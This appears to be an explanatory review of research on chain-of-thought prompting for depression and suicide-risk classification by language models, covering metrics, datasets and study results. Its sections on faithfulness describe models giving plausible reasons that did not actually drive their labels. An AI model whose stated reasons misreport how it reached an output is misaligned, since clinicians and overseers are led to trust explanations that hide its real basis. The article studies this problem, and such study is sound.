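# Does chain-of-thought prompting make language models' mental-health classifications more accurate, and do the stated reasons show what drove them?

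## What is being classified, and what accuracy and faithfulness mean

Researchers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read social-media posts, messages and interview transcripts and label each one for depression, symptom severity or suicide risk. Many of these classifiers use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt asks the model to write out reasoning steps before it answers. Developers hope that the steps will make the label more accurate and give clinicians reasons they can check. These two benefits need separate evidence, because a model can choose the right label and state reasons that had nothing to do with that choice.

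### One post, four tasks

An invented post will serve for the examples:

> I'm a dad of two. Since the divorce I wake at four every morning and can't get back to sleep. I used to love five-a-side and now I don't even want to go. Some nights I think the kids would be better off without me. I wouldn't do anything, I'm just so tired.

In binary depression detection, the model chooses between "depressed" and "not depressed", and most readers would probably choose "depressed" here. In symptom detection, it lists symptoms: disturbed sleep, loss of interest (anhedonia), fatigue and perhaps thoughts of death. It can get some right and miss others. In severity scoring, it places the writer on an ordered scale, such as minimal, mild, moderate and severe, or predicts his total score on a questionnaire.

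Suicide-risk classification also uses ordered levels, but different sentences matter. The early waking matters little. The level depends almost entirely on the line about the children and the assurance that follows it, which distinguishes a thought from an intention. A model could therefore detect depression well but classify suicide risk badly.

### Where the reference labels come from

To score a model, researchers need a reference label for each text, which they treat as the correct answer. In datasets of recorded interviews, these labels commonly come from the Patient Health Questionnaire. Its nine-item version, the PHQ-9, has one item for each symptom in the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for major depression. Respondents report how often each symptom has troubled them over the past two weeks, and each answer is worth 0 to 3 points. The PHQ-8 drops the ninth item, on thoughts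 of death or self-harm. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* describes a version in which "several days" means two to six days out of fourteen, "nearly every day" means twelve or more, and a total of 10 to 14 out of 24 counts as moderate.

*Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* reports that one survey left the item out because not all the interviewers were trained mental health providers. The omission matters a lot for the invented post because a PHQ-8 total does not reflect the thought about the children.

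Researchers often turn the total into a yes-or-no label by cutting it at 10. In a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States, 17,040 scored 10 or more. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports that 49.7% of them met the questionnaire's own rule for major depression and another 23.9% met its rule for a lesser depressive disorder. The researchers did not check either figure with an independent interview. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared the PHQ-9 with a diagnostic interview in 4,483 German adults and found only moderate agreement, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.43. The interview confirmed 54.5% of the cases the questionnaire identified, and the questionnaire identified 37.9% of the cases the interview found. A model that predicted the questionnaire's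 labels perfectly would still disagree with the interview to the same extent.

In most datasets of online posts, annotators read the text and assign a label. *Cognitive-Mental-LLM* (Patil and Gedhu, 2025) tested a model on five such datasets from Reddit. For one, four psychiatrists read the posts of 500 users and placed each user at one of five levels that draw on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS): supportive, indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt. For another, DepSeverity, two annotators sorted posts into four levels of depression, guided by the American Psychiatric Association's current manual, DSM-5.

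A model that agrees with such a reader, even an expert one, has not made a diagnosis. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, describe the semi-structured diagnostic interview as a guided conversation in which the interviewer can add questions and use clinical judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. An annotator has only the post, and cannot ask this father whether he has felt like this for two weeks or two days, whether an illness explains the tiredness, or whether he has ever had a manic episode. A clinician would want to know all of that before diagnosing major depression. Questionnaires measure severity and find people who may have depression, but researchers use validated interviews to classify them, as *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses based on screening tools* explains. So when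 a study reports that a model was 80% accurate, it means that the model matched a questionnaire or a reader 80% of the time.

### Four ways of asking

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chiefly using school arithmetic. They put eight example problems in the prompt with worked solutions, where earlier prompts had given only the answers, and large models then wrote worked solutions to new problems. In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues left out the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the model's response back to it with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" and took the label or number that came next as its answer.

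Neither group studied mental health. Their large gains came on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on commonsense questions, which may be more similar to reading a post than those puzzles are.

Here is how each approach would handle the invented post.

| Approach | What the model receives with the post | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, zero-shot | "Is the writer depressed? Answer yes or no." | "Yes." |
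| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | The same question, then "Let's think step by step." | "The writer wakes at four and cannot sleep again. He has lost interest in a sport he loved. He thinks his children would be better off without him. The answer is yes." |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | A few other posts, each with written reasoning and a label, then the question | "Sleep: early waking. Interest: lost. Self-worth: low. The answer is yes." (The layout copies the examples.) |
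| Reasoning model | The direct question alone | A stretch of reasoning, which some providers hide or shorten, then "Yes." |

Few-shot prompts can also leave out reasoning and give only example posts and their labels. Few-shot chain-of-thought therefore differs from a zero-shot direct question in two ways, because it adds both examples and reasoning.

Reasoning models are trained to reason before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Telling such a model to think step by step adds visible steps to reasoning that would have happened anyway. Patil and Gedhu used one of these models, OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tried two extensions of chain-of-thought prompting. Self-consistency has the model reason several times and keeps the most common label. Tree-of-thought lets the model explore branching lines of reasoning and back out of poor ones.

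### Measuring accuracy

Plain accuracy, the share of labels that match the reference, misleads when one class is much larger than the others. In the DepSeverity dataset, by Patil and Gedhu's count, 72.8% of posts carry the lowest label, "minimum", 8.2% are mild, 11.1% moderate and 7.9% severe. A program that labels every post "minimum" would be 72.8% accurate, compared with 64.2% for the best of Patil and Gedhu's reasoning prompts on the same dataset, but it would miss every severe case.

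Other measures vary in how clearly they show the program's shortcomings. The last column below gives its score on each measure, with the four levels numbered 0 to 3.

| Measure | Definition | Always "minimum" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | The share of each class that the model labels correctly (its recall), averaged over the classes | 25% |
| Macro F1 | The harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it uses a label) and recall, averaged over classes so that small classes count equally | 0.21 |
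| Mean absolute error | The average distance between the model's score and the reference score; lower is better | 0.54 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement on an ordered scale beyond what chance would give, with large errors costing more than small ones | 0 |
| Concordance correlation | How closely predicted and reference scores match in value, beyond rising and falling together; 1 is perfect | 0 |

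The program finds all of the "minimum" posts and none of the rest, so its recalls for the four classes are 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, which average to a balanced accuracy of 25%. Its precision on "minimum" is 0.728 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.84 for that class. The F1 for each of the other three classes is 0, so the macro F1, the average of all four, is 0.21.

Mean absolute error is kinder than it should be. An average error of about half a level sounds respectable, though the program is three levels out on every severe post. Quadratic weighted kappa deals with this by squaring the distance, so that calling a severe post "minimum" costs nine times as much as calling a mild one "minimum". The formula is

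κ = 1 − (Σ w·O) / (Σ w·E)

where w is the squared distance between two levels, O is the number of posts with a given pair of model label and reference label, and E is the number that chance would produce if the model used each label equally often but without regard to the post. For a program with only one answer, O and E are identical and kappa is zero.

Concordance correlation suits numerical predictions such as a PHQ-8 total. It equals twice the covariance of the predicted and reference scores, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. It is preferable to ordinary correlation because the last term lowers it when predictions are consistently too high or too low. A model that scored everybody exactly five points too high would have a perfect ordinary correlation, but it would push many people over the cut-off of 10.

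### Faithfulness, plausibility and grounding

None of these calculations use the stated reasons, meaning any text the model gives before or after its label to explain it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the distinction that most later work uses to judge such reasons, between plausibility and faithfulness. They were writing about language-processing systems in general, before chain-of-thought prompting existed. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The reasons given for a post's label are faithful if they name the cues (the symptoms, keywords or personal details in the text) that influenced the label.

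People cannot judge faithfulness by reading the stated reasons because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, readers who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. A psychiatrist who rates a model's reasons as excellent has measured their plausibility, not their faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction for highlighted passages in *ERASER*, a benchmark of general text tasks. Overlap with the passages that human annotators marked shows that the highlighting is plausible, but not that the model relied on it.

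Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, but the highlights would not show how the system reached any answer.

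In *Rethinking Large Language Models in Mental Health Applications*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised a related objection to mental-health researchers calling their systems interpretable because the systems generated explanations. They argued that generating an explanation does not make a model interpretable.

A claim in the stated reasons is grounded if the classified text supports it. Grounding is separate from faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not discuss it. "The writer has lost his appetite" is ungrounded, since the post does not mention food. "The writer wakes at four" is grounded, as a reader can quickly confirm. But a grounded reason may still be unfaithful. The writer does wake at four, but the model may have labelled him depressed because of the word "divorce".

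Accuracy and faithfulness can therefore come apart in both directions. Suppose that the reference label for the post is "depressed".

| Label | Reasons | What the model writes | What actually moved the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | "Depressed: early waking and loss of interest in football." | The early waking and the loss of interest |
| Right | Unfaithful | "Depressed: early waking and loss of interest in football." | The word "divorce"; the model would have given the same label to a divorced man who slept well |
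| Wrong | Faithful | "Not depressed: he says he is just tired and wouldn't do anything." | That closing sentence |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | "Not depressed: a normal reaction to a divorce." | The word "Dad"; with "Mum" in its place the label would have been "depressed" |

In both rows with the right label, the model writes the same words, and every claim it makes is true of the post. A clinician therefore can't tell these rows apart by reading the output carefully or by checking an accuracy score. A model that labels 90 posts in 100 correctly might have given faithful reasons for all of them or for none. This is also why Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness tests that don't use human-provided correct labels, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one.

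For a clinician, a wrong label with faithful reasons may well be safer than a right label with unfaithful ones. Anyone who reads that the model relied on "I wouldn't do anything" can see the mistake and overrule it. A right label with unfaithful reasons invites trust that may harm the next divorced patient. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge consults a program's prediction of reoffending.

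Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter, as the table does. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so none would meet a strict standard. The early waking might account for most of the classification of this post and the word "divorce" for some of it. Reasons that mention only the waking would then be partly faithful, and whether that is good enough depends on how the clinician will use them.

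## The case that reasoning step by step improves classification

Researchers who favour chain-of-thought prompting for mental-health classification usually start from how clinicians work. A clinician asks about mood, sleep, interest and other symptoms, and grades severity only after hearing the answers. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Depression Detection with Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, argue that a model which goes straight from text to label skips these steps. They say that nobody can audit its decision, that it combines finding symptoms with grading severity, which clinicians do separately, and that it misses symptoms people express indirectly.

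The point about indirect symptoms is the one that gives a reason to expect better labels. People often report a loss of pleasure by naming something pleasant and then negating it, as in one of Teng and colleagues' examples, "Family gatherings should be fun, yet they feel meaningless". The father in the invented post does the same when he writes that he used to love five-a-side and now doesn't even want to go. A model that reacts to single words might count "love" as a good sign. According to this argument, if the model has to write a sentence about his feelings towards football before it chooses a label, it must connect his past enjoyment with his present lack of interest.

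Large models may well reason step by step without writing the steps down. The argument for prompting them to do so therefore needs to be tested by comparing the same model on the same texts, changing only the reasoning. Some studies that claim a gain have not made this comparison.

### Four stages and 56 interviews

Teng and colleagues turned the argument into a prompt with four stages:

1. **Emotion analysis.** The model names the emotions in the text and gives each one's intensity, polarity and source. For the father it might write "sadness, high, negative, from a relationship".
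2. **Binary classification.** The model chooses "depressed" or "not depressed", following PHQ-8 guidelines. (It does so before it reasons about causes, so that later reasoning cannot have shaped this label.)
3. **Causes.** If the label is "depressed", the model ranks the social, biological, psychological and functional factors behind it and supports them with evidence from the text. The divorce and the early waking would probably come near the top. If the label is "not depressed", it lists protective factors instead.
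4. **Severity.** The model predicts a PHQ-8 total and picks one of five severity bands.

They tested the prompt on E-DAIC, the Extended Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, in which a virtual agent interviews people who have also completed the PHQ-8. The models received only the transcripts. The test set has 56 interviews. In 15 of them the person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, and only one person scored in the severe range.

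Teng and colleagues report results for four models with and without the staged prompt. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Max are ordinary chat models, while o3-mini and QwQ-32B-preview are reasoning models.

| Model | Concordance without | Concordance with | Mean absolute error without | Mean absolute error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.696 | 0.732 | 3.47 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.550 | 0.637 | 4.33 | 4.07 |
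| o3-mini | 0.625 | 0.677 | 3.84 | 3.68 |
| QwQ-32B-preview | 0.597 | 0.705 | 4.23 | 3.55 |

All four models improved on both measures, and QwQ improved the most. A 2025 review, *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis*, cites this result as confirming that explicit chain-of-thought prompting helps even models that already reason. The evidence for that claim is limited to two reasoning models and 56 transcripts.

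The gains also vary a lot. GPT-4o's mean error fell by 0.10 points on a 24-point scale, while QwQ's fell by 0.68. Teng and colleagues give no confidence intervals and report no repeated runs, and 56 interviews are too few to measure small differences reliably. All four models read the same 56 transcripts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate samples would be. If the prompt happens to work well on a few of those transcripts, it may well do so for every model.

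Teng and colleagues claim better classification accuracy, but they report only concordance and mean absolute error, which measure how well the predicted severity scores match the true ones. They do not report how many of the 15 people at or above the cut-off of 10 the models identified, with or without the prompt. Every predicted score could move slightly closer to the true score without changing anyone's classification.

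The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. Teng and colleagues ran three further models, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview, only with the staged prompt. GPT-4o without the prompt had a lower mean error (3.47) than any of the six other models with it. The closest was DeepSeek R1, at 3.49.

### Five Reddit datasets

Patil and Gedhu tested reasoning on much larger samples of online posts and found gains, but also some large losses. They gave o3-mini four reasoning prompts: plain chain-of-thought, self-consistency, few-shot chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought. The table compares these with direct prompting. They call the figures accuracy, but the figures match, to within rounding, the balanced accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper.

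| Dataset | What the label records | Direct prompting | Plain chain-of-thought | Best of the four reasoning prompts | Best minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaddit | Stress, yes or no | 72.5% | 79.1% | 79.1% | +6.6 points |
| SDCNL | Suicidal thoughts, yes or no | 64.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% | +5.2 |
| CSSRS | Suicide risk, five levels | 44.1% | 44.4% | 46.9% | +2.8 |
| RedSam | Depression, three levels | 51.1% | 41.3% | 42.6% | −8.5 |
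| DepSeverity | Depression, four levels | 65.6% | 40.7% | 42.7% | −22.9 |

The last column slightly overstates the benefit of the reasoning prompts because it uses the best of four, chosen after the results were known. Plain chain-of-thought alone would show almost no gain on CSSRS and a loss of 24.9 points on DepSeverity.

A larger problem is that Patil and Gedhu did not run o3-mini with a direct prompt. They copied the direct-prompting scores from *Mental-LLM*, a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that used other models because it appeared before OpenAI released o3-mini. Earlier studies had also split the datasets into training and test portions, whereas Patil and Gedhu tested on the whole of each one apart from RedSam, and in SDCNL they kept only posts of fewer than 128 words. The 6.6-point gain on Dreaddit could therefore come from the reasoning, the newer model or the different posts, and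 so could the losses, including the 22.9 points on DepSeverity.

Patil and Gedhu suggest that the declines are probably due to their more extensive test sets. That could be true for DepSeverity but not for RedSam, where they used the same test portion as other studies. They also suggest that the model loses track of details in long posts. But CSSRS has by far the longest texts of the five datasets and showed a small gain, while DepSeverity has some of the shortest and showed the largest loss. DepSeverity consists of the posts in Dreaddit with different labels. So on the same posts, the reasoning prompts produced a gain in detecting stress and a large loss in rating the severity of depression. The loss therefore had more to do with the four-level scale or the borrowed baseline than with the writing in the posts.

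The four reasoning prompts can be compared with each other more safely, because the model and the posts are the same. Extra reasoning helped very little. Self-consistency stayed within half a point of plain chain-of-thought on four datasets and gained 1.3 points on RedSam, while tree-of-thought was worse than plain chain-of-thought on all five. Adding worked examples (few-shot chain-of-thought) helped considerably on DepSeverity, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 64.2% and quadratic weighted kappa from 0.39 to 0.49. Without the examples, the mean absolute error there was 0.79 of a level, worse than the 0.54 of a program that labels every post "minimum". In Patil and Gedhu's own figures, few-shot chain-of-thought came last of the four on Dreaddit and SDCNL, although they write that it consistently outperformed the other prompts.

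### Earlier results with ChatGPT

Two studies from 2023 ran the same model with and without the reasoning prompt, which Patil and Gedhu did not do. Both used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, so their results are out of date, but their designs are still useful.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested chain-of-thought prompting on six datasets of short texts, most of them posts from Reddit or Twitter. They tried a direct question, a plain chain-of-thought prompt and an "emotion-enhanced" one, which told the model to consider the emotions in the post and explain its reasoning step by step. In a final version, they added one example response for each label, written by doctoral students in quantitative psychology. The scores below are weighted F1, in which large classes count for more than small ones.

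| Dataset | What the label records | Direct | Plain chain-of-thought | Emotion-enhanced | Emotion-enhanced with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | Depression | 82.41 | 82.90 | 83.10 | 84.22 |
| CLPsych15 | Depression | 56.31 | 50.47 | 58.24 | 61.63 |
| Dreaddit | Stress | 71.79 | 70.87 | 74.83 | 75.38 |
| T-SID | One of several conditions | 33.30 | 32.89 | 27.71 | 43.95 |
| SAD | Cause of stress | 54.05 | 52.92 | 56.68 | 63.56 |
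| CAMS | Cause of depression or suicidal thoughts | 33.85 | 38.76 | 42.29 | 45.99 |

Plain chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score on four of six datasets, and Yang and colleagues concluded that simply telling the model to reason was not effective for this kind of analysis. The emotion-enhanced chain-of-thought prompt scored higher than the direct question on five of the six, which they took as proof that it works.

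The wording of that prompt makes their conclusion hard to accept. For yes-or-no tasks, it told the model to return "Yes" or "No" first and then explain its reasoning, and the paper's sample response follows that order. A language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation written after the label cannot have improved the label. The gain on Dreaddit, for example, must have come from something else, perhaps the instruction to consider emotions.

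Small changes in wording could certainly have had effects of that size. Yang and colleagues also varied one phrase in the direct question, asking whether the writer was likely to suffer from "any", "some" or "very severe" stress. On Dreaddit, the weighted F1 scores were 53.10, 50.62 and 71.79 respectively. Changing "some" to "very severe" raised the score by 21 points, about seven times the gain from the emotion-enhanced prompt on the same dataset.

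*Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and Wang, 2023) reports a better-controlled result, though for a different task, detecting cognitive distortions. These are the habitual errors of thinking that cognitive behaviour therapy tries to correct, such as assuming that one knows what other people think. The paper's method, Diagnosis of Thought, has the model answer three questions before it labels anything. In the paper's example, a patient says that his advisor was quiet in a meeting and that he must have done something wrong.

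The model first separates the fact that the advisor was quiet from the patient's thought that he caused it. Next it gives reasoning for and against the thought. People do go quiet when someone has annoyed them, but the advisor might have been tired. It then describes the underlying pattern, here taking the blame for something that had many possible causes. Finally, it classifies whether the speech contains a distortion and, if so, which of ten types it is (in this case "personalization").

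Chen and colleagues compared this with a direct question and with plain zero-shot chain-of-thought. All the prompts described the ten types and gave examples of them. The data were 2,531 pieces of patient speech from public online forums, with a fifth held back for testing. The scores are averages over five runs.

ChatGPT's F1 for detecting any distortion rose from 73.5 with the direct question to 77.1 with plain chain-of-thought and 81.2 with Diagnosis of Thought. The standard deviations between runs were 1.2 points or less, so chance variation does not explain the rise. Naming the type of distortion was much harder, with weighted F1 rising from 19.2 to 20.2 to 22.3 across the same three prompts.

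This is good evidence that written steps can help a model on a mental-health task, since the steps came before the label and the comparison used the same model and data. However, the direct answers were a weak baseline. About 63% of the examples contain a distortion, so if the test portion has the same mix and the F1 is for the "distorted" class, a program that always answered "yes" would score about 77. That is higher than ChatGPT's score with direct answers and about the same as its score with plain chain-of-thought.

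Most of the gain in detection came from separating facts from thoughts, which raised F1 by 6.2 points on its own, while the other two stages together added 1.6. That first step slightly lowered the score for naming the type, and describing the underlying pattern raised it. Each stage seems to have helped with the question it most resembled, which fits the proponents' view that steps should follow the clinical task.

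The benefit disappeared with GPT-4. Its F1 for detection was 83.0 with the direct question, 82.0 with plain chain-of-thought and 82.8 with Diagnosis of Thought. Diagnosis of Thought gained 0.8 points for naming the type, less than the standard deviation between runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already have reached the upper limit on this dataset, and they could not rule out that it had seen the data in training. Teng and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, as GPT-4o was the best of their four models without the staged prompt and gained the least from it. A prompt that helps a weak model may therefore do little for a strong one, and the newest model in these comparisons dates from early 2025.

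### Training models to reason about mental health

More recent work trains the model to reason step by step. In *MIRAMIND*, first released in December 2025 as MentraSuite, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Mindora, starting from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. They chose training questions that another small model had answered wrongly, because they thought easy questions teach little reasoning. GPT-4o then wrote a chain of reasoning for each question. When its answer was wrong, it went back, tried another path or corrected a step, and the researchers discarded chains that never reached the right answer. They rewrote the remaining chains under headings such as "Symptom Analysis", each ending in a conclusion that had to agree with the answer.

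Mindora learned partly by imitating these chains and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. An answer received no reward if its format or length was wrong, or if a larger model found errors or inconsistencies in its reasoning. Otherwise, the reward depended on how correct the answer was.

Only three of the benchmark's 13 datasets involve the kind of classification at issue here, identifying a condition or a depression level from Reddit or Twitter posts. The others cover cognitive distortions, counselling strategies, psychiatry exam questions, summaries of medical reviews and misinformation. In the December results, Mindora had the highest average score, ahead of the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and Xiao and colleagues report that it beat Qwen3-8B on every dataset.

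Qwen3-8B is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of Mindora's training, but it can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Xiao and colleagues prompted all the models, including Qwen3-8B, to write structured reasoning in Mindora's format. Mindora had also trained on questions from most of the same datasets, which would probably have raised its scores even if it had learned only the answers. Measuring what the reasoning contributed would require a second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same questions with the answers alone.

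A side result from Xiao and colleagues counts against the idea that general reasoning ability helps. Among open models of about 32 billion parameters, ordinary chat versions and reasoning versions of the same family differed only slightly in overall score. The researchers infer that mental-health tasks need specialised reasoning that general training does not supply. Another possible explanation is that these tasks depend less on reasoning than the researchers assume.

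Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) imitated the clinician more closely in *Mental-R1*. They argue that a professional starts with several possible interpretations of a case and becomes more certain as evidence accumulates. Their model has to write out five stages in order: the event, whether the person sees it as a threat, whether they feel able to cope, their emotional and behavioural reaction, and the resulting mental state. For the father, these might be the divorce, a sense of loss, the feeling that his children would be better off without him, the withdrawal from football, and depression.

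During training they also adjusted how varied the model's wording could be at each stage. They measured this by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it favours one. The training objective adds the average entropy of stage t, multiplied by

β = −M · tanh(t − τ)

where M sets the strength of the effect and τ is the turning point. Before the turning point β is positive, so training rewards the model for keeping its options open. After it, β is negative and training rewards commitment.

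Wang and colleagues report that their method's average weighted F1 across eight public mental-health datasets was 10.4 points higher than that of the best competing reinforcement-learning method. This figure compares two ways of training a model to reason, so it doesn't measure the gain over a model that answers directly.

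## The case that it makes no difference or does harm

Sceptics argue that written steps help a model with arithmetic because each line holds a result that the next line needs, but that labelling a post involves little work of that kind. A psychiatrist who places the invented father at "ideation" on a suicide-risk scale reads the whole post, compares it with a written definition of each level (the rubric) and picks the closest fit. There is no intermediate result to carry forward, so writing out steps should add little.

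Reasoning steps might also make the labels less accurate. A model that answers immediately bases its label only on the rubric and the post, while a model that reasons first also bases it on what it has just written. If it has written three sentences about divorce, exhaustion and lost interest, those sentences may push the label up to a level that the rubric reserves for people with a method or a plan.

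### Gains in maths, losses in clinical text

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct prompting from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic puzzles, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

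To find out why, the researchers separated planning (turning a problem into equations or a short program) from execution (working through the plan to an answer). Most of the gain came from execution, and little came from having a plan alone. A suicide-risk rubric supplies something like a plan, such as checking for passive thoughts and then for a method, but leaves hardly anything to execute. The experiments used general tasks and models from 2024 or earlier, so they give a reason to expect little benefit from chain-of-thought on mental-health posts but don't measure it.

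Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on text closer to clinical practice, using 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once working step by step. Working step by step lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while weaker models tended to lose more. The other 13 models improved by at most 2.2 points.

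Wu and colleagues also grouped four models' responses by length of reasoning and compared each group with direct answers to the same questions. The loss grew with length, from roughly 5 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o, and shrank when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the original text. Both results fit the idea that long reasoning departs from the evidence, but neither proves it, because models write more about hard cases and might fail on those however long the reasoning is.

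Wu and colleagues' headline figure also averages over tasks such as extracting drug names from notes and writing summaries, which have little in common with rating a post. Some of the loss may come from unusable output. For one analysis, they kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when reasoning, which implies that some did not.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that, on 4,183 medical questions, step-by-step prompting made the medical model MedGemma change 750 right answers to wrong ones and 512 wrong answers to right ones. In one case, the model's reasoning identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but as it continued it drifted to a final answer of neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse.

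### Suicide risk in long posts and short statements

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested the sceptics' argument directly on mental-health posts. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and a psychiatrist placed each one at one of four levels:

- **Indicator:** no clear personal risk, as when someone asks how to help a friend.
- **Ideation:** hopelessness or passive thoughts of death, without a plan.
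- **Behavior:** active suicidal thoughts, with a method, access to means or urgency.
- **Attempt:** a past or imminent attempt, or a farewell.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, labelled the posts using two prompts with the same rubric. The direct prompt allowed only a single-letter answer. The chain-of-thought prompt had the model work through four questions before giving its letter: whether the post concerns the writer or someone else, whether the thoughts are passive or active, whether there is a plan, means or urgency, and whether there is evidence of an attempt. For the father, the answers would be himself, passive, no and no, which gives "ideation".

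The model also labelled 405 single-sentence statements that a clinician had written to fit the levels, such as "I am tired of being alive" for ideation. High-risk F1, in the last row below, measures how well the model separates the two upper levels from the two lower ones.

| Measure | Posts, direct | Posts, chain-of-thought | Statements, direct | Statements, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
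| Accuracy | 0.591 | 0.450 | 0.721 | 0.765 |
| Macro F1 | 0.562 | 0.435 | 0.671 | 0.685 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.696 | 0.468 | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.537 | 0.824 | 0.284 | 0.277 |
| High-risk F1 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.879 | 0.852 |

On the Reddit posts, chain-of-thought prompting made every measure worse. The model labelled about 73 fewer posts correctly than with direct prompting, and the 95% confidence intervals for macro F1 do not overlap (0.519 to 0.599 for direct prompting, 0.391 to 0.476 for chain-of-thought). Each post also cost three times as much. Both prompts used the same model, posts and rubric, and the label came after the reasoning. Patil and Gedhu did not make this kind of comparison. The main weakness of Krishnan and colleagues' comparison is that it tested chain-of-thought on only one model.

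The reported reversal on the short statements is only partial. Chain-of-thought labelled about 18 more statements correctly than the direct prompt, but its weighted kappa and high-risk F1 were lower. The direct prompt made about 113 errors, nearly all of them off by a single level, while chain-of-thought made about 95, which were off by almost 1.2 levels on average. Large errors matter most when the label decides how urgently someone responds.

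Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the type of text explains the difference. Reasoning may help the model interpret the one signal in a short statement, but a long, untidy post offers many details to reason about, and the model may stray from the rubric. They add that comparing two types of text can show a reversal but cannot establish its cause. The two sets differ in more than length. The label "attempt" applies to 41% of the posts but only 11% of the statements, and each statement's label is the category it was written to illustrate. Having the model label shortened versions of the same posts would be a better test.

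One clinician, the co-author Jungjin Kim, wrote the rubric and the clinical prompt, then labelled all 516 posts. Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 of the posts, and the three clinicians' ratings of a post never differed by more than one level, but the other 496 labels are his alone. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with him. This doesn't obviously favour direct prompting, since both prompts used his rubric, but reasoning that another psychiatrist would accept could still count as an error.

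### What missed cases cost

Screening determines whose message a clinician looks at more closely. A false alarm takes some of the clinician's time and may worry the patient. A missed case can do much more harm, because nobody follows up or finds out about the mistake.

Kim, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety*, had five models read 606 messages that people with diabetes had sent to their doctors. Of these, 306 showed symptoms of depression or anxiety. With a zero-shot prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was almost never wrong when it flagged a message (precision 1.00), but it missed about 98 of the messages with symptoms (recall 0.68). Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary chat model, missed about 15 (recall 0.95) and had the highest F1 of the five, 0.93 compared with 0.81 for o1.

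Kim and colleagues see some merit in o1's tendency to flag fewer messages, because clinicians may abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. In a real inbox, far fewer than half of the messages would show symptoms. If 100 in 1,000 did and the models' error rates stayed the same, Llama would find 95 of them and raise about 80 false alarms, while o1 would find 68 and raise almost none. A clinic with enough staff to check about 175 flagged messages would probably prefer Llama.

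None of this shows that reasoning caused the misses, because the two models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and how readily they answer "yes". DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.90, so results vary a lot among reasoning models. Comparing different prompts on the same model avoids these differences between models.

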